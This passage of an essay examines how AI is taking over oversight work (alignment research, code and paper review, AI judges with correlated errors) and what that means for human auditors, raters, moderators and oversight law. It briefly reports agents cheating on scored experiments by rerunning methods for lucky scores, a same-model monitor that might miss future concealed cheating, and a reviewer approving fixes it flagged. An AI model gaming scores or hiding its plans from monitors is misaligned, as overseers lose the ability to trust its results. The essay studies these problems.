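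The agents were less impressive at finding new directions. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used the same published technique. An AI judge rated the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking about as novel as the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge considered new, the novelty scores rose well above the human ones, but in Petri's audits the methods did better on one problem and worse on the other. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, so this experiment provides no evidence that the researchers had better ideas.

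In both experiments, agents had a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such score. A researcher may have to judge whether a set of experiments adds up to a convincing case that a model is safe, and people often get this wrong. If agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones reviewers can't see. An overconfident safety assessment could then lead a company to release a dangerous model, even if no agent intended harm. The two experiments don't test this argument, because they used problems where the score could expose a bad idea.

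### Reviewing code and papers

In code review, a colleague or an AI reviewer reads a change and suggests corrections before programmers add it to a project. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 56.5 percent of suggestions from people and 16.6 percent of suggestions from AI agents. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI suggestions were wrong, since programmers may trust colleagues more or ignore a tool that comments on everything, but unused suggestions do little to improve the code.

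AI did worst in a study of changes to the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about such changes, then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the whole project to read. The best reviewer reproduced 3.9 percent of the concerns, and the worst reproduced 1.3 percent.

Human and AI reviewers commented on different things. Formatting accounted for 19 percent of the AI comments and 2.8 percent of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments pointed out that something was missing, compared with 5.4 percent of the AI comments. A reviewer has to know what the project needs to notice a missing rule, because nothing in the file points to the gap. The test gave AI no credit for useful points that the human reviewers had overlooked, so it measures how well AI can replace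 them, not how useful it is alongside them.

An AI reviewer can also raise a concern about a piece of code and still approve it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed software fixes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the fix anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. The concern wasn't necessarily about the real fault. A stricter rule for rejecting fixes might still have caught some of the 163, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

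AI reviewers have an advantage in checking material that people don't have the time or patience to examine. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had read the papers' computer code and found errors in it. One remarked that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", although the error found there might invalidate the paper's main data. Another checked an AI reviewer's criticism by asking Claude Code.

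### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Using one AI system to check another is cheap, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they always miss the same faults, they both miss 10 percent, and the second check is worthless. For cases in between, when both have the same miss rate p:

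share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation between errors | Share of faults that both miss | Missed out of 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 290 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 600 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

The two middle values come from measurements by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who studied AI judges that decide which of two answers is better. Developers often use such judges to train other models, and they tend to trust a verdict more when several judges agree. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. To estimate how many independent judges they were worth, Hossain and colleagues used a standard formula, in which n is the number of judges:

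effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of examples, about the safety of answers, the three were right about 71 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote did no better.

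Hossain and colleagues found that buying the checker from a different company does little to avoid the problem, because the errors of strong judges from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same company. Adding weaker open models to the strong ones provided more independent evidence, but the mixed group was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges voting alone because the weak judges made so many mistakes.

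Models can share errors because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. Suppose the insurer's claims agent and its auditor both learned that policies exclude storm damage to fences, but this insurer's policy covers it. The agent wrongly refuses a claim, and the auditor confirms the refusal because it makes the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they often made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Errors coincided more among the more accurate models.

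This distorts the grades that models give each other. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know the right answer. This second problem arises when an older model checks a newer one.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges and 39 models and found that every judge favored models similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family of models estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model did better, scoring 51 percent to the Qwen model's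 41 percent.

AI judges of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, in which case some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

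### How AI checks create false confidence

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can make oversight look better while it gets worse. Cheap AI checks let companies verify more of their work, but if the checker fails in the same ways as the system it checks, the quality of the work can decline while the share counted as verified holds steady.

Suppose the insurer's agents decide 10,000 claims and get 200 wrong. An AI auditor checks every claim. The company believes that the auditor misses 10 percent of errors, as it did in tests on other systems. But the auditor is based on the same model as the agents and misses 60 percent of their errors, so it reports only 80. The company concludes that there were about 89 errors and that the auditor missed 9, when it actually missed 120. Nothing in the auditor's reports would reveal the problem.

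To find out, the company needs some claims whose correct outcome it knows from another source. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to measure a judge's accuracy and the mistakes it shares with other judges. For claims, people would probably have to supply most of these examples, though a few hundred might be enough.

A person can be a useful second checker even if she is worse than AI. If two AI systems each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss the same 6 percent. If a person who misses 30 percent replaces one of them, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the pair will miss only 3 percent. Some cases are hard for everyone, so a person's errors won't be fully independent. But *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found that when people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people found something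 the AI had missed 78 percent of the time. The faults that only people catch are a better argument for keeping human auditors than the claim that people are more accurate, although this argument gets weaker as AI improves. If two AI checkers together miss only 0.1 percent of faults, a person may not find enough of the remainder to justify her wage.

Anthropic's August experiment relied on AI for much of its oversight. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and a monitor based on the same model approved the code before each trial. Opus 4.8 also reviewed the records afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of those 39 cases, an unchanged method had been rerun in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning,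 but warns that future models might not.

### What people still do

In the alignment experiments, people chose the problems and decided what would count as success. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the test measured the right thing. Wen and colleagues think designing such tests is becoming the bottleneck in alignment research, replacing having and testing ideas. That would be the kind of new work people have usually taken up when machines took over older tasks.

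AI already does part of the work of oversight, auditing and alignment research. Anthropic's evaluation agent was writing working tests in 2025, and that December the company released Bloom, a tool that generates tests for whatever behavior a researcher describes, though the researcher still has to know what to describe. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

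There is some evidence that AI can also help find behavior that nobody planted. During the 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found that when two copies of the model talked to each other for long enough, they very often began to express spiritual bliss. The agent produced the conversations, but people still had to read them and decide which were worth reporting.

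## How people in jobs created by AI have fared

When a person decides which of an AI auditor's transcripts are worth reporting, she also produces an example that developers can use to train the next auditor. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the knowledge that AI can draw on grows in two ways:

growth of knowledge = δ × K × (hours of research) + β × (hours of expert checking)

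K is existing knowledge, δ (delta) is the productivity of research, and β (beta) is the capture rate, or how much of the experts' work ends up in a form that AI can learn from. The first part of the formula represents ordinary research. The second represents a by-product of checking, which grows even if the checkers don't want to improve AI.

Suppose the insurer's auditor settles 20 difficult claims a week and types a short reason for each decision. After 50 weeks, the company has 1,000 decisions, with reasons, on claims that were too hard for its AI. Once the AI has learned from them, similar claims stop reaching her. The company pays her well because she can settle claims that the AI can't, so how long her job lasts depends on how often new kinds of difficult claim turn up.

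An auditor could refuse to explain her decisions, but that would help only if other auditors refused too. Suppose 1,000 auditors each earn $60,000 a year, and a data company offers each of them $10,000 to explain how they decide hard claims. If they all accept, AI replaces them five years sooner. Each auditor who accepts contributes a thousandth of that, or about two days, which costs her $300 in wages. She is therefore $9,700 better off accepting, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, each auditor gains $10,000 and loses $300,000 in wages, minus whatever she earns from other work.

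Catalini and colleagues compare experts' situation to a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that experts will inevitably automate their own class. "Inevitably" is too strong for knowledge that only a handful of people have, since they could agree to keep it to themselves. The conclusion is more convincing for work that thousands of people in many countries can do. Many employees also have no choice, because their work software records their decisions.

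### Where the next checkers would come from

The same model predicts a shortage of future experts as AI takes over beginners' routine work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Their full formula for experience includes formal study as well as practice, but study can't easily make up for a lack of practice:

new experience is proportional to study^γ × practice^(1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) measures the importance of theory, from 0 to 1, and is high for theoretical physics and low for running a start-up. Suppose γ is 0.3 for auditing. If beginners get half as much practice, they gain 38 percent less experience each year, and they would need five times as much study to make up for it. With no practice, they gain no experience however long they study. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate γ for any occupation, but they think it is well below 1 in many jobs where mistakes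 have serious consequences.

They hope AI can provide realistic simulations, perhaps better than the experience beginners get by chance at work. Somebody would still have to pay for them, because a trainee in a simulator produces nothing her employer can sell, unlike a junior auditor, who earns a wage while she learns.

Evidence on whether junior jobs are disappearing is mixed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent. In Denmark, the effects were smaller than 1 percent. In newer research cited by Noahpinion, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that companies tend to hire more people when they adopt more AI, including for entry-level jobs. This doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, because growing companies may hire more people and adopt more AI at the same time.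 Even if junior hiring has dropped, any shortage of experienced checkers would take years to appear.

### Prompt engineers

Prompt engineers wrote instructions to get useful answers from early chatbots. In 2023, the job supposedly paid $200,000 a year and required no coding, as Fore (2025) recalls in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*. Searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30 per million, according to People Matters.

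Many people looking for work searched for prompt engineering jobs, but employers never had many to fill. Indeed's economist Allison Shrivastava told reporters that prompt engineering had rarely been an official job title. Employers usually made it part of other roles, such as machine learning engineer, according to TechSpot. AI models also got better at interpreting requests and began responding to unclear ones with questions, so they took over part of the task and left the rest to everyone who uses them. Few people lost jobs as prompt engineers because few had ever held one, but those who enrolled in the new prompt engineering courses were preparing for a career that hardly existed.

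### Raters and annotators

Far more people have found work judging chatbots' answers, and developers use their judgments to train the models. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had for years employed people to rate search results. In 2023 it began recruiting "super raters", including writers and teachers, to review and rewrite the output of Google's AI products. The first full-time super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, but later recruits hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. By September 2025, GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people from the project. Goreja (2025) reported in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that some feared they had trained the AI systems that replaced them.

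Their fear fits the Codifier's Curse, but it isn't the only explanation. The workers say GlobalLogic was also replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones, and two of those it dismissed complained to the US labor relations board that they had been treated unfairly. Raters had been trying to organize since late 2023, and their group had reached about 60 members. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. If so, the group included about half a percent of them. Its members were also asking for better pay and conditions, not trying to withhold their judgments, so even their organizing wouldn't have slowed the training.

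In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the generalist tutors who helped train its chatbot, Grok, and said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. Gulf News's *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reported that membership of the annotators' chat channel dropped from 1,500 to just over 1,000. Less than nine months later, xAI stopped hiring specialists for the team too, according to *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts training Grok that June in the hundreds. If the specialist team did grow tenfold, it must have been small to begin with.

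Expert data work kept growing elsewhere. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, to produce training data for AI companies, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who do this work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and employees earning extra money in the evenings.

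*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), explains why AI companies want these experts. AI improved quickly at programming because computers can automatically test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Narayanan expects AI to remain weaker at tasks whose results are hard to verify, but the companies are paying these professionals to make such tasks easier to verify.

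One worker, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined a Mercor project with several hundred others, writing questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging them, and found it interesting and well paid. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had ended. She had been counting on the income to rent an apartment. Mercor soon offered her another project, which began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

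### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Social media companies created the job long before ChatGPT came out in 2022, but it is much like checking AI's work because moderators compare each item with a written standard.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on AI (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta was aiming for 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Layoffs at Meta and TikTok affected hundreds of moderators in Ireland and Spain, though the companies moved some of the work elsewhere, according to Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos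 de moderación en Europa* (2026). TikTok was still cutting moderators in favor of AI in November, and some of those it had fired were fighting back, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

According to RTÉ, Meta said that people would continue to review content, while AI took over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas such as scams and illegal drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Few people will miss reviewing graphic material, but Meta also judged AI better suited to dealing with changing tactics, the kind of novelty that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes people handle better than machines.

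*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of AI content moderation from Meta and some of its employees. The company says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. Employees describe "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and say the AI removes legitimate posts because it misses nuance, especially in languages other than English.

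Both could be right. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, human moderators misjudge 45 easy ones and 15 difficult ones, while AI misjudges 22 easy ones and 30 difficult ones. AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes (52 instead of 60) but misjudges twice as many difficult posts. Users also most need to reach a person about difficult posts, and employees say this has become much harder.

### Meta's risk reviewers

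Before Meta changed a product, its reviewers checked whether the change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. People did almost all of these reviews until 2025, when internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of them (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project only if it involves new risks or the team asks them to.

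Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, although the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Some of the reviewers' work went to product teams instead of AI. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta evaluates them on. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

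Five months after the plan became public, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, reportedly laying off more than 100 people (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

The change also created a new task. Meta said it was auditing its automated system's decisions on projects that no person had assessed. This audit is almost the same as the insurer's, but Allyn and Bond don't report whether people or AI do it.

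### Jobs people held first and tasks they never had

In these cases, people did all the work before AI did any large part of it. The cases differ in how clearly AI caused the later cuts.

| Work | First clear decline | Did AI take over the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Spring 2023 | Partly; the rest became part of other jobs |
| Rating Google's AI products at GlobalLogic | Summer 2025 | Unclear; cheaper raters took over some of it |
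| General tutoring at xAI | September 2025 | Unclear; the company said it wanted specialists instead |
| Risk reviews at Meta | October 2025 | Largely, by Meta's account |
| Content moderation at Meta and TikTok | 2026 | Largely at Meta, though some work moved elsewhere |

Tasks that AI did from the start are harder to find, because nobody lost a job that a reporter could write about. When Katya applied to Mercor, for example, an AI system called Melvin interviewed her and asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor has used AI interviewers since it was a recruitment platform for engineers, so its growth created interviewing work that recruiters never got. If it interviewed ten applicants for each of its 30,000 contractors, at half an hour each, the interviews would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 recruiters. Similarly, Anthropic's automated safety-testing tool, Petri,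 holds thousands of test conversations with other AI models, and no company ever employed people to do that on the same scale.

### Retraining while AI improves

People who lose a job to AI can train for another, but the new job has to last long enough to repay the cost of training. Suppose a former claims clerk takes a two-year course that costs her $20,000 in fees and $40,000 in lost wages, and then earns $15,000 a year more than she otherwise would. She breaks even after four years in the new job, six years after starting the course. GlobalLogic began dismissing people from its super-rater team when the team was about two years old.

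AI can improve a great deal during a two-year course. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent matched the professionals on 2.5 percent of the index's freelance projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later, when a student who began a two-year course in October 2025 would have been just over halfway through.

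Freelancers also find clients, agree on what to produce and deal with complaints, so this doesn't mean AI can do 41 percent of their jobs. The best agent still failed on more than half of the projects. But people choosing what to study have to guess which tasks people will still be needed for in several years, and a test on which AI scored close to zero in 2025 would have been a poor guide a year later.

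The World Economic Forum expects 64 percent of workers to need new skills by 2032 and says 14 percent may not get the training, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. Employers can shorten retraining by teaching people on the job, and workers who already know a field may need only a few weeks to learn to check AI's work in it. Katya began within minutes of signing her second contract. But more people can compete for a job that is easy to learn, so it is likely to pay less.

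### How many people oversee AI

Oversight still employs few people. A 2024 UK government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, estimated that about 524 UK firms sold AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, and that they employed roughly 12,500 people. In 2025, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. Some 600 did technical work such as alignment research, and the other 500 worked mainly on governance and policy or in supporting roles. His count leaves out most of the compliance staff who oversee AI in ordinary companies. Both totals have probably grown since.

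About 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The share is 8.5 percent for women and 3.9 percent for men. If the overall average applies to the United Kingdom, about 1.9 million of its roughly 34 million workers have highly exposed jobs, which is about 150 such workers for every person in an assurance firm. If employment in assurance grew tenfold, the additional jobs would be enough for only about 6 percent of those 1.9 million workers.

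Exposure measures whether AI could do much of a job, not whether an employer will use it that way, so most of the 1.9 million may keep their jobs. The number of people working in oversight also depends on how it is defined. Data workers who judge AI's answers, 30,000 of them at Mercor alone, far outnumber alignment researchers. Software developers also spend more and more of their time checking code AI has written. If all this work counts, many people already do oversight, but most do it as part of another job or on short contracts.

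### Human work that has grown

AI has also created many jobs outside oversight. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, as *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The Economist, which Noahpinion quotes, puts the total at about one million new US jobs. About 320,000 of these are in five industries central to the data center boom. Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have gained another 730,000 above trend. Advertised wages for installation and maintenance jobs at data centers are about 40 percent higher than for similar jobs elsewhere.

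Most data center jobs are existing occupations in a new place. An electrician wiring a server hall does largely the same tasks as one wiring a hospital, so the growth in these jobs comes from higher demand for work that AI can't yet do. That growth helps workers, but it depends on companies continuing to build at today's pace, and it doesn't show that people get the new tasks AI creates.

The growth in deployment jobs is better evidence that people are getting new tasks. Companies now employ "forward-deployed" engineers, who adapt AI models for particular customers, and heads of AI, who decide how to use the technology. Job postings for heads of AI, directors of AI and AI engineers have roughly doubled since 2023–24. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, estimates in preliminary research that about 1 percent of professional jobs are now AI jobs. Software developers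 have grown as a share of total employment even though AI writes more of their code, partly because someone has to decide what the code should do and check whether it is right.

These jobs are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032 but expects AI to account for only 400,000 of them.

### What layoff counts can and can't show

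Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers have laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in recent years, so the layoffs attributed to AI would be about 0.3 percent of the total. Employers have begun to give AI as a reason for cutting jobs, but the count doesn't establish whether AI caused those cuts.

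Some companies have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales or too much hiring. When Meta laid off 8,000 people, Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, called the cuts partly real restructuring around AI and partly "AI-washing" (Logothetis, *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*). Blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes would make the count of AI-related layoffs too high.

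The count misses other job losses. If Meta sends less work to an outside moderation company, that company may dismiss its moderators without mentioning AI. When Mercor ends a project, its contractors lose their income without a layoff. A company that gives a new audit to AI has nobody to lay off. Comparing The Economist's one million new jobs directly with some 200,000 layoffs is therefore misleading, because the first figure estimates how far employment has risen above its earlier trend, while the second includes only dismissals that an employer publicly blamed on AI. The Economist does think the new jobs more than offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles as well.

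US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported. Unemployment that low is strong evidence that AI has not yet put a large part of the workforce out of work, but it is much less informative about oversight jobs, because there are so few of them. If all 30,000 of Mercor's contractors lived in the United States and lost their work at once, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. The rise might be even smaller, because the official survey counts people as employed if they did one hour of paid work in the survey week, as Katya did in the week her first project stopped.

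## Keeping people in oversight by law, liability and preference

Even if an AI system audits claims better and more cheaply than a person, an insurer might keep employing a human auditor. The law might require one, a regulator might want somebody to hold responsible, or customers might refuse to accept a machine's decision as final. Whether the auditor would catch any errors is a separate question, on which researchers have a fair amount of evidence.

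### A rule in place of an advantage

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, people keep the newest tasks because machines can't do them. A law that reserves a task for people lets them keep it even when machines can do it. In the earlier worked example, reserving one new task in five for people would slow the fall in the labor share from 5 percentage points per round to 4. Permanently reserving a tenth of all tasks would keep the labor share from falling below 10 percent.

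Such a law also removes the ceiling on a person's pay in Restrepo's later model, because no amount of compute may legally replace her. Her pay then depends on how badly the employer needs the task done and how many other people are eligible to do it. An auditor with a scarce license could earn a great deal, while one whose post is open to any adult may earn little more than the minimum wage.

This leaves the rest of the economy worse off. In the earlier example of software inspection, a law that reserved inspection for people would cut the number of usable programs from 5,050 a day to 100. The inspectors would be very well paid, and everyone else would have a strong reason to want the law repealed. A rule that requires a person for only a few decisions does much less harm but keeps far fewer people employed.

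### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, border control and medical devices. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

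Article 14 requires a person who can step in, but that person doesn't have to examine every decision. The article sets no number of overseers and no minimum time per case. The oversight measures only have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For a system that makes thousands of fairly harmless decisions a day, one trained employee who can stop it might be enough.

The rule is much stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a system produced 1,000 matches a day and each person took five minutes to check a match, two checks per match would take about 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. But EU or national law can waive the requirement where it would be disproportionate for police, migration,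 border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be the main users.

None of this applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the AI Act Documents copy of *Article 14*. The Act's preamble also calls for some protection that doesn't depend on people. Systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they can't override, according to *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

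The insurer's claims agents would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not deciding whether to pay for a burst pipe. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has since 2018 let people demand human intervention in many cases where a company makes a serious decision about them by automated means alone. How much human work this creates depends on how many people ask. A company can't necessarily escape the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the machine decides. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automatic score itself counted as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

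### American rules and Amodei's proposal

California has gone further in health insurance. Since January 2025, it has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, although software may help and may approve claims. This rule fully reserves a task for people, because the number of human decisions has to grow with the number of refusals.

Laws on auditing AI mostly specify the result an audit must produce. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. A spreadsheet can do the main calculation, which compares how often the tool selects men, women and members of different ethnic groups. The law is stricter about who is responsible for the audit, since the auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. Few employers seem to comply. *Null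 Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, though some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit, but these developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

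Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation that goes beyond disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's pace. Under the second principle, government agencies or organizations they license would test every frontier model for dangers such as loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block a model's release, its use inside the company or further training. The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access to a company's safety practices and risk controls as its employees.

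The principles, as Stanton reports them, cover independence at length but don't specify whether the evaluators must be human. A licensed testing organization could do most of its work with AI, much as Anthropic does with Petri. It is harder to imagine an AI as an embedded evaluator, since much of the job is talking to staff and hearing about problems that nobody wrote down. But each company's team of embedded evaluators could be small.

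Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. A law would make this compulsory for its competitors too. Amodei considers that essential because one reckless company is enough to endanger the public. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised legislation on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

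### Somebody to sue

When an auditor signs a report, the people who rely on it know whom to hold responsible if it is wrong. An AI system can't take on that responsibility, because it has no property for a court to seize and no career to lose. But a company can be held responsible even if no person reviewed the decision that caused the harm, since it can pay damages, lose its license and buy insurance. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

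Driving is one case where a company can replace a licensed person. California used to require a human driver, but it now issues permits for cars with nobody at the wheel to companies that meet its safety conditions and can show that they could pay $5 million in damages.

Liability keeps a person in a job mainly where the risk of losing money isn't enough to deter a company. A company can go bankrupt before it has compensated its victims, and the managers responsible may leave before the harm appears. For this reason, US law makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports, and those who willfully certify a false one face up to 20 years in prison. The threat gives them a reason to insist on good checks, but they don't do the checks themselves. Because only two people have to sign for the entire company, this kind of accountability creates almost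 no work for anyone else.

If an insurer's auditor had to sign every decision and answer for it personally, much of her pay would compensate her for the risk. Suppose she signs 500 decisions a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $200,000 judgment against her. The expected cost is $2 per signature, or $1,000 a day. She has less than a minute for each decision, so she can do little to reduce the risk. The insurer could spend the same $1,000 on liability insurance instead, and its customers would be just as well protected without her.

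The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they have little control over. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, accusing her of watching a video on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had given her the job of watching a car that almost always drove itself.

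### When people want a person

Restrepo doubts that a preference for human service would protect much work. He thinks enough computing power can make up for whatever an AI therapist or doctor lacks in "human touch", and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child away from a far better AI system because it lacked that touch. In his model, preference only increases the compute needed to replace a person. If the compute needed rose from 50 chip-hours a day to 200, the ceiling on the person's pay would be four times as high, but that ceiling would still fall with the price of compute.

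This seems right for people who want to get well, but less so for people who want somebody to have listened. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues found that participants judged sympathetic replies written by AI to be more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. More compute can't remove that difference as long as people know they are dealing with a machine.

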